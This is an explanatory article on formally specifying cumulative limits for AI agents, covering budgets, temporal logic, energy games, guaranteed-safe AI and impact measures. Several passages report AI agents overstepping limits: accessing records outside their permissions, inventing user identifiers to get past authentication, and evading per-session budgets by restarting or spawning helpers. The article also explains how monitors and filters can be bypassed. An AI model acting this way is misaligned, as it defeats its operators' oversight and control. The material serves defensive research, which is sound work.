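# Formal specification of cumulative and long-run properties of AI behavior

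## Rules for single steps and rules for whole trajectories

Formal specification means writing down what a system must and must not do in a mathematical language, precisely enough that a computer can check the system against it. Engineers do this for aircraft controllers, processors and network protocols. AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or an email account, are harder to specify because they can obey a rule at every step and still do great harm in total. To prevent this, a specification has to limit a quantity measured over many steps, such as a running total or a long-run average.

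Suppose an agent administers a network with 1,000 security settings and may change at most one of them per step. After 1,000 steps, each within the rule, all 1,000 settings may have changed. Write $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$, here the number of settings the agent changes. The rule is $c_t \le 1$, and under it the total can reach $n$ after $n$ steps. Tightening the rule is no way out. To hold the total to 50 over 1,000 steps by a limit on single steps alone, the owner of the network would have to allow 0.05 of a setting per step, which is to say none. A budget $B$ does the job directly:

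$$c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_t \le B \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

With $B = 50$ the agent can make its fifty changes in one morning or over a year, and then it has to stop.

### States, policies and horizons

A state is a description of the system and its environment at one moment. An action is one move by the agent, such as a command, a file edit or a payment. A run of the system produces a trajectory (or trace), the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ of states and actions. A prefix is the first part of a trajectory. A per-step rule is a condition on each state or action, regardless of earlier ones. A cumulative property is a condition on a quantity summed or averaged along the trajectory. The horizon of a guarantee is the number of steps it covers.

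Much of the mathematics in this field uses a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a known probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each next state $s'$. Once the policy (the rule by which the agent chooses its actions) is fixed, the MDP gives a probability for every set of trajectories one might worry about. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include any information about the past that a rule needs. For a budget, that information is the total so far.

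### What the final output hides

In practice, many tests of AI agents score only the final answer and do not check even single steps. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures what such scoring misses. It studies the harness, the software around a language model that hands it tools and passes messages between agents. Its benchmark, HarnessAudit-Bench, has 210 tasks in eight domains, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. Every task is an ordinary request without malicious intent, but the environment contains plausible decoys, such as records that resemble the right ones and lie outside the agent's permissions. The benchmark logs each tool call, resource access and message, and keeps the judging rules hidden until the run ends, so the audit does not depend on the agent's own account of its work.

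An agent can open forbidden records during a run and still end with a correct and harmless answer. Across ten combinations of model and harness, higher task completion was associated with lower compliance. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness had the highest completion score, 0.82 out of 1, but scored 0.43 for staying within its boundaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro in the open-source harness OpenClaw scored 0.56 for completion and 0.77 for compliance. It also had the best overall score, 0.41 by the paper's own formula, although the paper's text gives the best score as 0.32. Violations rose with the number of actions the agents executed. Spreading the work over several agents lowered adherence from 0.91 to 0.64 for tool use and from 0.85 to 0.63 for resource access.

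These actions violate rules about single steps, so a check on each action could in principle have blocked them. The network settings are a harder case because there is no forbidden step for an auditor to find. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on agents built from large language models (LLMs), nevertheless rates runtime monitoring, which checks actions while the agent runs, as the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. The guarantees from runtime monitoring extend one step or a few steps ahead. The survey also highlights an experiment with agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task.

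### Always, eventually, until

The standard language for properties of trajectories is temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought to the analysis of programs in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- $\mathbf{G}\,(c \le 1)$, "always": at every step the agent changes at most one setting.
- $\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{restored}$, "eventually": at some step the original configuration is back in place.
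- $\neg\mathit{write}\ \mathbf{U}\ \mathit{approved}$, "until": a person approves at some step, and the agent writes nothing before then.

A per-step rule has the form "always P", where P is a condition that depends only on the current step. Any violation shows up in some finite prefix of the trajectory, so the rule is a safety property in the technical sense. The formula stating that the configuration will "eventually" be restored is a liveness property, because no finite prefix can rule out a later restoration.

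Model checking automatically and exhaustively compares a model with such a formula. The program explores every state the model can reach and looks for a trajectory that breaks the formula. For an "always" formula, it looks for one bad state. For an "eventually" formula, it looks for a loop that the system can repeat forever without the desired event occurring. If the program finds such a trajectory, it prints the trajectory so the engineer can see what went wrong. If the search finishes without finding one, the formula holds on all trajectories, including infinite ones, because a system with finitely many states can only run forever by revisiting some of them.

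A system with a thousand on/off settings has $2^{1000}$ possible states, about $10^{301}$, which is too many for any program to visit one by one. Model checkers instead treat large sets of states together or leave out detail that the formula does not need.

### Counting up to a fixed limit

None of the three operators adds anything up. A budget with a fixed integer limit still fits into temporal logic, though, because the running total can become part of the state. Give the model an extra variable $k$ that starts at 0, and update it at each step by

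$$k \leftarrow \min(k + c_t,\ B + 1).$$

The value $B + 1$ represents any amount over the limit. The budget is now the plain formula $\mathbf{G}\,(k \le B)$, which constrains each state separately.

For the network with $B = 50$, the counter takes 52 values. Suppose the owner installs a gate that blocks further changes once $k = 50$. To check the gate, the model can track only how many settings the agent has changed, not which ones, which reduces the reachable states from $10^{301}$ to 51. The checker immediately confirms that the total never exceeds 50, whatever the agent does.

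The encoding has a price. The counter can multiply the number of states by $B + 2$, so a budget of a million units can make the model about a million times larger. Costs have to be whole numbers, or fractions that one can rescale to whole numbers. One can also do without the counter and write the limit into the formula. With $\mathit{change}$ for "the agent changes a setting" and $\mathbf{X}$ for "at the next step", the limit of two changes is

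$$\neg\,\mathbf{F}\,(\mathit{change} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,(\mathit{change} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{change})),$$

and the formula gets longer with every unit of $B$.

Both methods fail when the total has no fixed limit. One example is the rule that an agent must never have deleted more files than it has backed up. Each backup raises the number of deletions allowed, and that number has no bound fixed in advance. Every formula of ordinary temporal logic is equivalent to a machine with finitely many states, say $N$, that reads the trajectory step by step. If the machine reads $N + 1$ trajectories that begin with 0, 1, 2, and so on up to $N$ backups, two of these beginnings, with $i$ and $j$ backups and $i < j$, must leave it in the same state. If $j$ deletions and then only harmless steps follow, the trajectory with $j$ backups obeys the rule and the one with $i$ backups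 breaks it, but the machine accepts both or rejects both. So no formula of this logic expresses the rule. Richer logics have sums built in, but for some of them model checking is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always halts with the right answer.

### Step n + 1

Many guarantees cover only a finite horizon, because the verifier cannot handle a longer one or the model does not support it. A guarantee for $n$ steps depends only on the first $n$ steps. Suppose two policies behave identically through step $n$, after which one does nothing and the other switches off every remaining safeguard. They satisfy exactly the same properties with horizon $n$, so proving such a property cannot distinguish them.

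Extending a guarantee past a finite horizon requires a different kind of argument, which shows that the starting state lies in some safe set and that every possible step from any state in that set stays in the set. The gate with $k \le 50$ meets both conditions, so its guarantee holds for any number of steps.

### The guaranteed-safe framework

Verifying ordinary software means checking the program, but an AI agent does harm outside its program, so a proof of its safety also needs a mathematical model of its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) turned this observation into a research programme and named it. The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee based on three components. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its environment, including the uncertainty about those effects. The safety specification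 describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges to such a bound as computation increases. It doesn't have to prove perfect safety. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), and they want level 8 or higher for strong assurance. Ordinary testing ranks near the bottom.

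Cumulative limits fit this framework well. In one of its worked examples, the specification for managing a computing centre includes compliance with legal caps on computation, which are a form of budget. The paper excludes specifications that evaluate the state of the world without bound, because a system must be able to satisfy its specification completely, leaving no pressure to optimise further. A specification can therefore require a system to keep total harm below $B$, but generally not to make total harm as small as possible.

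The guarantee weakens over longer horizons because the world model can be wrong at each step. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, then a policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model meets it in reality with probability at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 0.90 at 100 steps, 0.37 at 1,000 and below 0.01 at 5,000.

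The framework handles long deployments by running the system for a finite horizon, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This works for harm that depends only on the present state, but it works for a budget only if the counter carries over between periods. Otherwise, a system allowed to change 50 settings per period could make 1,000 changes over twenty periods while staying within the limit in each one.

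The largest public effort of this kind is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that has run since mid-2024, at first under David Dalrymple. Its original aim was a "gatekeeper" workflow in which powerful AI acts in critical domains only through verified channels. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems for this workflow. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that the needed abilities would probably arrive without it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, reports that £18 million moved from that part to open-source tools for modelling and proof. It also attributes the change to a lower likelihood of timely international agreement on a gatekeeper. The first application is now cybersecurity,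 and the programme ends in late 2027.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main objection is that the world model cannot be good enough. Andrew Dickson argues this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), on the grounds that proofs concern systems of symbols and the physical world is not one. Engineers formally checked the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but the proof covered neither the landing nor a short circuit in the computer. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body of some 36 trillion cells over years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered one minimal cell for twenty minutes. He expects at most guarantees about rough approximations "over short periods of time". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adds that the framework leaves the problem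 unsolved because someone must still show that the world model matches the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But the AI's ability to predict the world does not give human auditors a model they can read, which weakens this argument.

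*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the framework, gives the better reply. A world model can be sound without being exact. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would check whether any of its proteins could open a way into a human cell, without simulating a human body. This test is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. While the system runs, a monitor compares observations with the model and switches to a conservative backup controller when they diverge. In one such design, the verifier needs to check only a couple of steps ahead that the backup could still return the system to safety.

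A critic in the comments on the same post called it "risible" to expect overapproximations that are both sound and informative. How far that is true depends on the domain. The defence claims that the approach can work for power grids, supply chains and software, but not for chatbots or settings where individual people's choices matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than a hundred contributors, concluded in July 2026 that current methods cannot yet give strong assurance for frontier AI systems as a whole.

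Cumulative properties sharpen the dispute because the overestimates in cautious bounds add up. Suppose an agent makes 0.01 changes per step on average, and the best sound model can only certify that the average is at most 0.1. Over 1,000 steps the real total is about 10 and the certified total is 100, so the verifier rejects a limit of 50 that the agent would easily have met. The backup controller needs adjusting too, because an agent cannot undo its use of the limit the way an overheated machine can cool down. The region from which the backup can recover must take the running total into account. If the agent has used 49 of its 50 changes, the backup has to reach a safe stop with at most one more.

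The objection is much weaker on the network itself, because settings are discrete and the gate can count every change that passes through it without modelling what the agent will do next. The modelling problem returns when the quantity being tracked is itself a prediction, such as the damage that a changed setting will eventually cause.

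## Budgets and energy levels: limits on a running total

The gate on the network's settings counts changes up to 50 and then blocks further ones. It could equally count down from a budget $B$. Let $r_t$ be the budget that remains before step $t$, so that $r_0 = B$ and $r_{t+1} = r_t - c_t$. The total cost stays within $B$ exactly when $r_t$ never falls below zero. The advantage of counting down is that the same notation works when the remaining amount can rise again, as a battery's charge can.

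### The remaining budget as part of the state

Like the upward counter, the remaining budget $r$ becomes part of the state, so each state $s$ of the model turns into pairs $(s, r)$. The system starts in $(s_0, B)$. An action $a$ with cost $c(s,a)$ moves it from $(s, r)$ to $(s', r - c(s,a))$, where $s'$ is the next state as before. The gate allows the action only if

$$c(s,a) \le r.$$

This per-step check is enough, because $r$ starts at $B$ and no allowed action can take it below zero.

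Before an action happens, the gate needs at least an upper bound on how much of the budget the action will use. The agent also needs some action that uses none of the budget, such as waiting. Otherwise it can reach a pair from which the gate allows no action.

A budget also affects planning. With 40 changes left, the agent may sensibly replace a doubtful setting, but with one left it may do better to save that change. A policy that depends only on $s$ cannot treat these cases differently, so the best policy under a budget generally has to depend on $r$ as well.

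With whole-number costs, the model can grow by a factor of $B + 1$, one less than with the upward counter, because the gate makes a breach unreachable. With several budgets, these factors multiply. Limits of 50 changes, 10,000 dollars and a million tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) give $51 \times 10{,}001 \times 1{,}000{,}001$, or about 510 billion, combinations for each original state. A coarser unit shrinks the model, but the verifier then has to round every cost up to avoid underestimating spending. If it counts money in units of 100 dollars, a hundred one-dollar purchases use up the whole 10,000-dollar budget.

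This problem arises only in an exhaustive search. The gate stores one number per budget, and a proof by the argument above does not require listing the values of $r$.

### Credit that can be refilled

Some totals move in both directions. A battery charges and drains, and the rule from the previous section, that an agent must never have deleted more files than it has backed up, gains a unit with every backup. Chatterjee and Doyen (2010), in *Energy Parity Games*, describe such systems as a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are steps. Each edge carries a whole-number weight, positive for a gain and negative for a cost. With a starting credit $e$, the energy objective requires

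$$e + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } n.$$

An ordinary budget is the special case in which $e = B$ and every weight is $-c_t$. When gains are also possible, the initial credit a system needs is no longer obvious. The finite initial-credit problem is to decide whether some finite amount lets the system run forever. The minimum initial credit is the smallest such amount.

Take three states X, Y and Z in a loop. The edge from X to Y has weight −3, the edge from Y to Z has weight +1, and the edge from Z back to X has weight +2. The weights sum to zero, so each loop ends where it began, but the credit needed depends on the starting point:

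| Start | Running total over one loop | Credit needed |
|---|---|---|
| X | −3, −2, 0 | 3 |
| Y | +1, +3, 0 | 0 |
| Z | +2, −1, 0 | 1 |

If the last weight were +1 instead of +2, every loop would lose one unit, and no finite credit would last.

### Computing the minimum credit

For larger graphs, a fixed-point algorithm finds the answer. Let $v(q)$ be the minimum credit in state $q$. To take an edge of weight $w$ from $q$ to $q'$, the system must arrive with at least $v(q')$, so before the step it needs

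$$\max(0,\ v(q') - w).$$

If the agent can choose between several edges, $v(q)$ is the smallest of these numbers. The algorithm sets every $v(q)$ to 0, recomputes them all from this formula, and repeats until nothing changes. For the loop above, the values of X, Y and Z go from (0, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 0) and then to (3, 0, 1). Another round changes nothing, so these last values are the credits in the table.

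When no finite credit is enough, the values would rise forever, so the algorithm needs a bound past which it can stop. Chatterjee and Doyen give the bound $(|Q| - 1) \cdot W$, where $|Q|$ is the number of states and $W$ is the largest weight in absolute value. A credit of this size suffices in every state where any finite credit does. Here the bound is $2 \times 3 = 6$. If the last weight is changed to +1, the value of X climbs to 3, 4, 5, 6 and then 7, which exceeds the bound, so no finite credit is enough.

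Each value can rise at most $(|Q| - 1) \cdot W + 1$ times before the algorithm stops, so the running time grows in proportion to $W$. An extra decimal digit in the weights can make the run ten times longer. This makes the algorithm pseudo-polynomial. It is practical for small weights but slow for large ones, such as costs recorded in cents on accounts worth millions.

### An adversarial environment

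Some of an agent's steps depend on users, other programs or chance. A cautious model treats these steps as an opponent's moves in a game on the same graph, where the agent picks the edge in some states and the opponent picks it in the others. The agent wins from a given credit if it has a strategy that keeps the total non-negative whatever the opponent does. This model requires a complete list of the environment's possible moves, but not their probabilities. The algorithm stays almost the same, except that in the opponent's states $v(q)$ is the largest of the numbers instead of the smallest.

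The values also give a better gate, which allows a move to $q'$ only if the agent would arrive with at least $v(q')$. Suppose that an agent at state Z could wait without using any units, as well as take the edge to X. An agent with no credit could take the +2 edge and arrive at X with 2 units, where the only way onward uses 3. A gate that checks only whether the total is non-negative would allow this move, even though the agent could not then continue without the total going negative.

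In a game with one resource, neither side needs memory. If the agent can win, it can do so by always choosing the same edge in the same state. If it cannot, the opponent can defeat it at every starting credit with one fixed choice per state. Either strategy is short and easy to check, so the problem of deciding who wins is in NP ∩ coNP. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists has been open for decades. In October 2026, Soleymani and Farina (2026) improved the best known bound in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. Their method solves these games in quasipolynomial time, slightly more than polynomial, by using the equivalence between these games and games about long-run averages. At about the same time, OpenAI released preprints with separate quasipolynomial algorithms for the long-run-average games.

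Soleymani and Farina study the general problem of finding a point that a map leaves in place, given that the map never moves two points further apart. Their algorithm keeps a box around the unknown point. In each round, it determines which face it can safely move inward for each coordinate, then shortens every side of the box by an eighth.

An agent can easily stay within a budget by doing nothing, so Chatterjee and Doyen also study games in which the agent must keep its energy from running out while returning to some useful task again and again. The agent needs memory to do this. In one of their examples, it recharges at one end of a path and works at the other. If the path has ten edges that each use 10 units of energy, a round trip uses 200, so the agent must take a one-unit charging step 200 times and keep count. With $n$ states and weights up to $W$, the count can reach $2(n-1)W$. Deciding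 who wins is still in NP ∩ coNP.

### Several resources at once

With several resources, each edge carries a list of weights and every total must stay non-negative. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games*, proved that deciding whether some starting credit suffices is then coNP-complete, even when all weights are −1, 0 or +1. The opponent's fixed choices are a short certificate for a "no" answer, but a "yes" answer has no short certificate in general, unless NP equals coNP, because the agent may need a strategy with memory. If the agent must use a strategy without memory, the problem is NP-complete, even with only two resources. The difficulty comes mainly from the number of resources, since for any fixed number the problem is pseudo-polynomial, as it is for a single resource. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026)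 uses this fact.

Chatterjee and colleagues also give a small example in which testing an agent only against opponents that never vary their choice would lead to a credit that is too low. The opponent repeatedly chooses between two branches. The agent can survive the first branch with credit (2, 0) but not with (1, 1). On the second, it must trade one unit of either resource for one unit of the other. Starting from (2, 0), the agent survives an opponent that always picks the same branch. But an opponent that varies its choice can start with the second branch, where the agent's only possible trade leaves it with (1, 1), and then switch to the first, which the agent can no longer survive. Credits of (2, 1) or (3, 0) are safe against every opponent.

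### Harm within the limit

An energy objective limits the net total, so gains can offset harm indefinitely. In the loop with weights −3, +1 and +2, an initial credit of 3 is enough forever, yet after 1,000 loops the losses add up to 3,000. That is fine for a battery, because recharging undoes the use. But backing up a thousand worthless files does not restore a thousand deleted ones, even though the two cancel in a total of backups minus deletions. Where gains do not repair the harm, the specification needs a second total that counts only losses. If losses are whole numbers, a budget of $B$ on that total allows at most $B$ steps with a loss, however long the system runs.

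Resets open a wider gap because $m$ sessions permit a total of $mB$, as with the limit of 50 changes per period. The agent can also use $2B$ within minutes by using up one budget at the end of a session and the next at the start of another. A reset is harmless only if the earlier harm is gone by then. If the agent can restart itself or launch a helper with a fresh counter, it chooses $m$, so the budget doesn't limit the total.

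The counter should therefore belong to whatever the budget protects, such as the network, and be stored where the agent cannot change it. This matters for language-model agents because operators typically create them for one task and then discard them (Ye and Tan, 2026, *Agent Contracts*), and a counter inside the agent is lost with it. Running many copies side by side, each with its own budget, also multiplies the total.

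### Metering AI agents

Most formal work on agent budgets so far concerns money and computation, which are easier to measure than harm. Ye and Tan open with a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a team of four asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026 across 21 agent frameworks. The cases come from public GitHub issues, so they show that overruns recur in independent projects, but not how common they are.

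Ye and Tan give each agent a limit $b_i$ on each resource $i$ and require that its consumption satisfy $c_i(t) \le b_i$ at all times. When an agent delegates work, the limits it hands out must add up to no more than its own. The number of tokens in a call to a language model is known only once the call has finished, so a monitor can stop the next call but not the current one. If no call uses more than $c_{\max}$ tokens, a monitor enforcing a limit of $B$ tokens can guarantee that the total stays below $B + c_{\max}$, but the total may exceed $B$. In one of their 50 trials with a three-agent research team, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor stopped it. The paper still reports zero violations of its delegation rule because that rule concerns the limits the agents received, not what they consumed.

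In another of their experiments, on 70 programming problems, agents under a contract used an average of 3,461 tokens, 90% fewer than the 34,606 used by agents without one. They solved 52.9% of the problems and the others 60.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The contract also halved the permitted number of revisions and changed the prompts, so the token limit accounts for only part of the reduction in tokens.

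To guarantee $B$ itself, the gate has to subtract the largest possible cost before a call and refund the difference afterwards. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime system that hosts agents, works this way. If a call's consumption is unknown, it charges the full reservation. It also charges every cost to all of the agent's ancestor processes, so an agent cannot get around the limit by starting a helper with a fresh counter. Reserving the largest possible cost leaves some of the budget idle. Khan's default estimator reserves four to six times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens first reduces the reservation to about the actual cost, but adds one to two seconds to each call.

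Delegation creates a further problem when agents run at the same time. If two helpers both read that 10 dollars remain and each spends 8, both pass the check and the total is 16. Khan uses the type system of the programming language Rust to make a budget a value that a program cannot copy or spend twice, so the faulty program does not compile. In the experiment, a counter without proper locking overshot its limit in all 30 runs, while Khan's version and a properly locked Python counter never did. The types protect against programmers forgetting the lock, but the program still enforces the limit with ordinary arithmetic at run time.

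These limits don't cover costs that the meter fails to record. For reasoning models, providers bill for hidden tokens that the usual output limit does not cap, so Khan excludes these models from the guarantee. The total also depends on the provider reporting usage truthfully, and a cancelled call may report none. An invoice will eventually reveal errors in a monetary total, but there is no invoice to check for lost trust or leaked data.

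### A proof for every action a model can emit

A gate is software, so it can have bugs. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the layer between a language model and the outside world, without assuming anything about the model. The proof treats the model as a procedure with no body, which may return any value of a fixed type called Action. The test case is PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines with four kinds of action. The proof, written in the verification language Dafny, covers every sequence of these actions, including those from a model that is broken or trying to get out.

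The first part of the argument is that an abstract model of the layer satisfies the policy for all action sequences. The second is that each step of the detailed model of the real layer corresponds to an abstract step with the same action, and obeys the policy if the abstract step does. By induction, the detailed model never emits a forbidden event. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path through the program in under three seconds.

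PocketFlow's policy already contains a small budget. Besides confining file reads to one folder and tool calls to an approved list, it requires that the number of steps never exceed a fixed maximum, which is a budget with a cost of 1 per step. A general budget would fit the same framework, because its policies may refer to the state before and after each step. If the layer emits an event $\mathit{spend}(x)$, the policy would require

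$$x \le r \quad\text{and}\quad r' = r - x,$$

where $r'$ is the remaining budget afterwards, and any other event would have to leave $r$ unchanged. A budget kept this way would inherit the proof's coverage of all possible actions. The proof has no horizon, and it would not need redoing for a more capable model.

The proof would give no assurance that $x$ is the true cost of an action, because it would treat $x$ only as a number attached to that action. If changing a setting is assigned a cost of 1 but brings down a hospital's network, the arithmetic is still correct. If one of the actions is "run any shell command", the budget can count the commands but can't measure their effects. Moon and Varshney likewise note that the strength of their own guarantee depends on how narrow the action interface is.

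The guarantee also assumes that every outside effect passes through the verified layer, and agents do look for other routes. In the transaction experiment that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights, a filter blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They invented user identifiers to get past authentication and found unsafe paths that the filter did not cover. These figures come from a single study, and its filter was not formally verified, but verifying a filter does not prevent unsafe actions that bypass it.

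Other gaps are specific to running totals. Each run in the theorem begins in the initial state, so if the program starts with a full budget, the proof applies separately to each restart, and $m$ restarts permit a total of $mB$. To prevent this, the initial state would have to load $r$ from storage. The model also leaves out concurrency, which is where Khan's careless counter failed.

A specification can also be vacuous. In one of Moon and Varshney's runs, the language model wrote a specification in which the list of tool calls never changed. The list stayed empty, so the rule that all tool calls must be on the approved list was trivially true, and the specification passed all three automatic quality checks. The equivalent for a budget would be a model in which $r$ never decreases.

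### From a sentence to a rule

Users state budgets in ordinary language, and *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) automates the translation into formal rules. A language model splits a request into small factual questions about what the agent did. The system reads numbers directly from structured logs where it can and uses the language model to answer the rest. It then assembles a set of Dafny rules, which an automatic solver checks. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most 800 dollars, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for 450 dollars and a hotel for 300. The total of 750 dollars is within budget, but the flight lands on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on the 15th, so the verdict is "unsafe".

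Across three benchmarks and seven agent models, the paper reports an average accuracy gain of 16.6% over a language model that judges the same records directly. The gains range from 5 to 31 percentage points and are largest for detecting deception. A 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by agents ten times its size with over 90% accuracy. When the system told the agent which rules it had violated and let it try again, the safety score of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds, while that of a 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 30.8% to 49.4%. Retrying works in a benchmark, but a real agent that has overspent cannot recover the money by revising its answer.

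These accuracies measure agreement with other AI models, because the correct labels came from a vote of three frontier models. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main comparison. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model's two tasks, splitting up the request and extracting the facts.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* collects evidence on how often such translations are right. On the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to today's error rate. The gap between valid and correct output matters more, because a checker rejects an invalid formula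 but accepts a valid one with the wrong meaning. The survey found no study of open-ended tasks in which fewer than 10% of translations had the wrong meaning.

The inequality in a budget is hard to get wrong, and the mistakes are in what goes into the sum. If the translation leaves out the airline's baggage fee, the solver still confirms that 750 ≤ 800, but the trip can cost more than 800 dollars.

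## Limits on total change to the environment

A budget limits what an agent uses up, but sometimes the concern is how far the agent has moved its surroundings from where they were. Stating such a limit takes a distance $d(x, y)$ between states. The distance is zero only when $x$ and $y$ are the same state, it is equal in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality

$$d(x, z) \le d(x, y) + d(y, z),$$

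so a detour through $y$ is never shorter than the direct way. For the network with 1,000 settings, the simplest distance is the number of settings on which two states differ.

### Distance travelled and distance from the start

A specification can use such a distance in three ways:

- a step limit, $d(s_t, s_{t+1}) \le \delta$ for every $t$;
- a path limit, $d(s_0, s_1) + d(s_1, s_2) + \dots + d(s_{n-1}, s_n) \le B$ for every $n$;
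- a distance limit, $d(s_0, s_n) \le B$ for every $n$.

The path limit is an ordinary budget in which the cost of a step is the size of the change. Applying the triangle inequality once per step gives

$$d(s_0, s_n) \le d(s_0, s_1) + d(s_1, s_2) + \dots + d(s_{n-1}, s_n),$$

so every trajectory that respects the path limit also respects the distance limit with the same $B$. The converse fails. An agent that switches one setting off and on again for 1,000 steps is never more than 1 away from the start, but it has travelled a distance of 1,000. A path limit of 50 stops it after 25 rounds, when the network is exactly as it was at the beginning. The step limit with $\delta = 1$ allows all of this.

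The right limit depends on the harm. If the setting is a firewall rule, the network is exposed each time the rule is off, and the path limit counts those periods while the distance limit does not. If the agent is trying out settings and putting them back, harmless testing uses up the path limit.

A penalty that looks like a path limit can act as a distance limit. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews a penalty equal to the change at each step in the agent's distance $D_t$ from a reference state. This penalty, $D_{t+1} - D_t$, is negative when the agent moves back toward the reference state, so without discounting the penalties sum to $D_n - D_0$ and the changes in between cancel. An agent could therefore take the whole network down and restore it with no net penalty.

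### Penalties for side effects

Most research on limiting total change comes from AI safety, where such quantities are called impact measures. Much of it dates from 2017 to 2020 and concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. A designer can easily reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but cannot list everything it should avoid breaking on the way. The proposed remedy was to subtract a general penalty for changing the environment:

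$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The deviation $d$ need not be a true distance, and is not one in the best-known proposals.

A penalty is weaker than a limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, want this flexibility, since an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette but should not break a vase to save a few steps. However, nobody knows in advance how much change a given penalty weight $\beta$ permits. The usual advice is to start with a high $\beta$ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that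 the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing harm as $\beta$ is lowered.

Krakovna and colleagues measure change by what the agent can no longer bring about. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is the largest expected value of $\lambda^N$ over all policies, where $N$ is the number of steps needed to get from $x$ to $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over the set $S$ of all states, compared with the baseline:

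$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\ 0\big).$$

Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, so they penalized breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. The paper compares the two measures in a gridworld, a small game on a grid of squares, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a longer route and push it aside. Relative reachability prevented the irreversible push with every baseline, while the older measure did not prevent it with any.

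The measure still works poorly as a budget because it levels off as damage accumulates. Suppose there are $k$ vases that the agent can break but not mend, and $\lambda = 1$. After $j$ vases break, $2^{k-j}$ of the $2^k$ combinations of broken and intact vases remain reachable, so the deviation from the starting state is $1 - 2^{-j}$. The first vase adds 0.5, and all the vases after the tenth together add less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this if someone knew the right weights.

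Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachability with the ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), takes a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, $Q_i(s, a)$ is the most discounted reward of type $i$ that the agent could collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent receives

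$$r(s, a) - \beta \cdot \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}.$$

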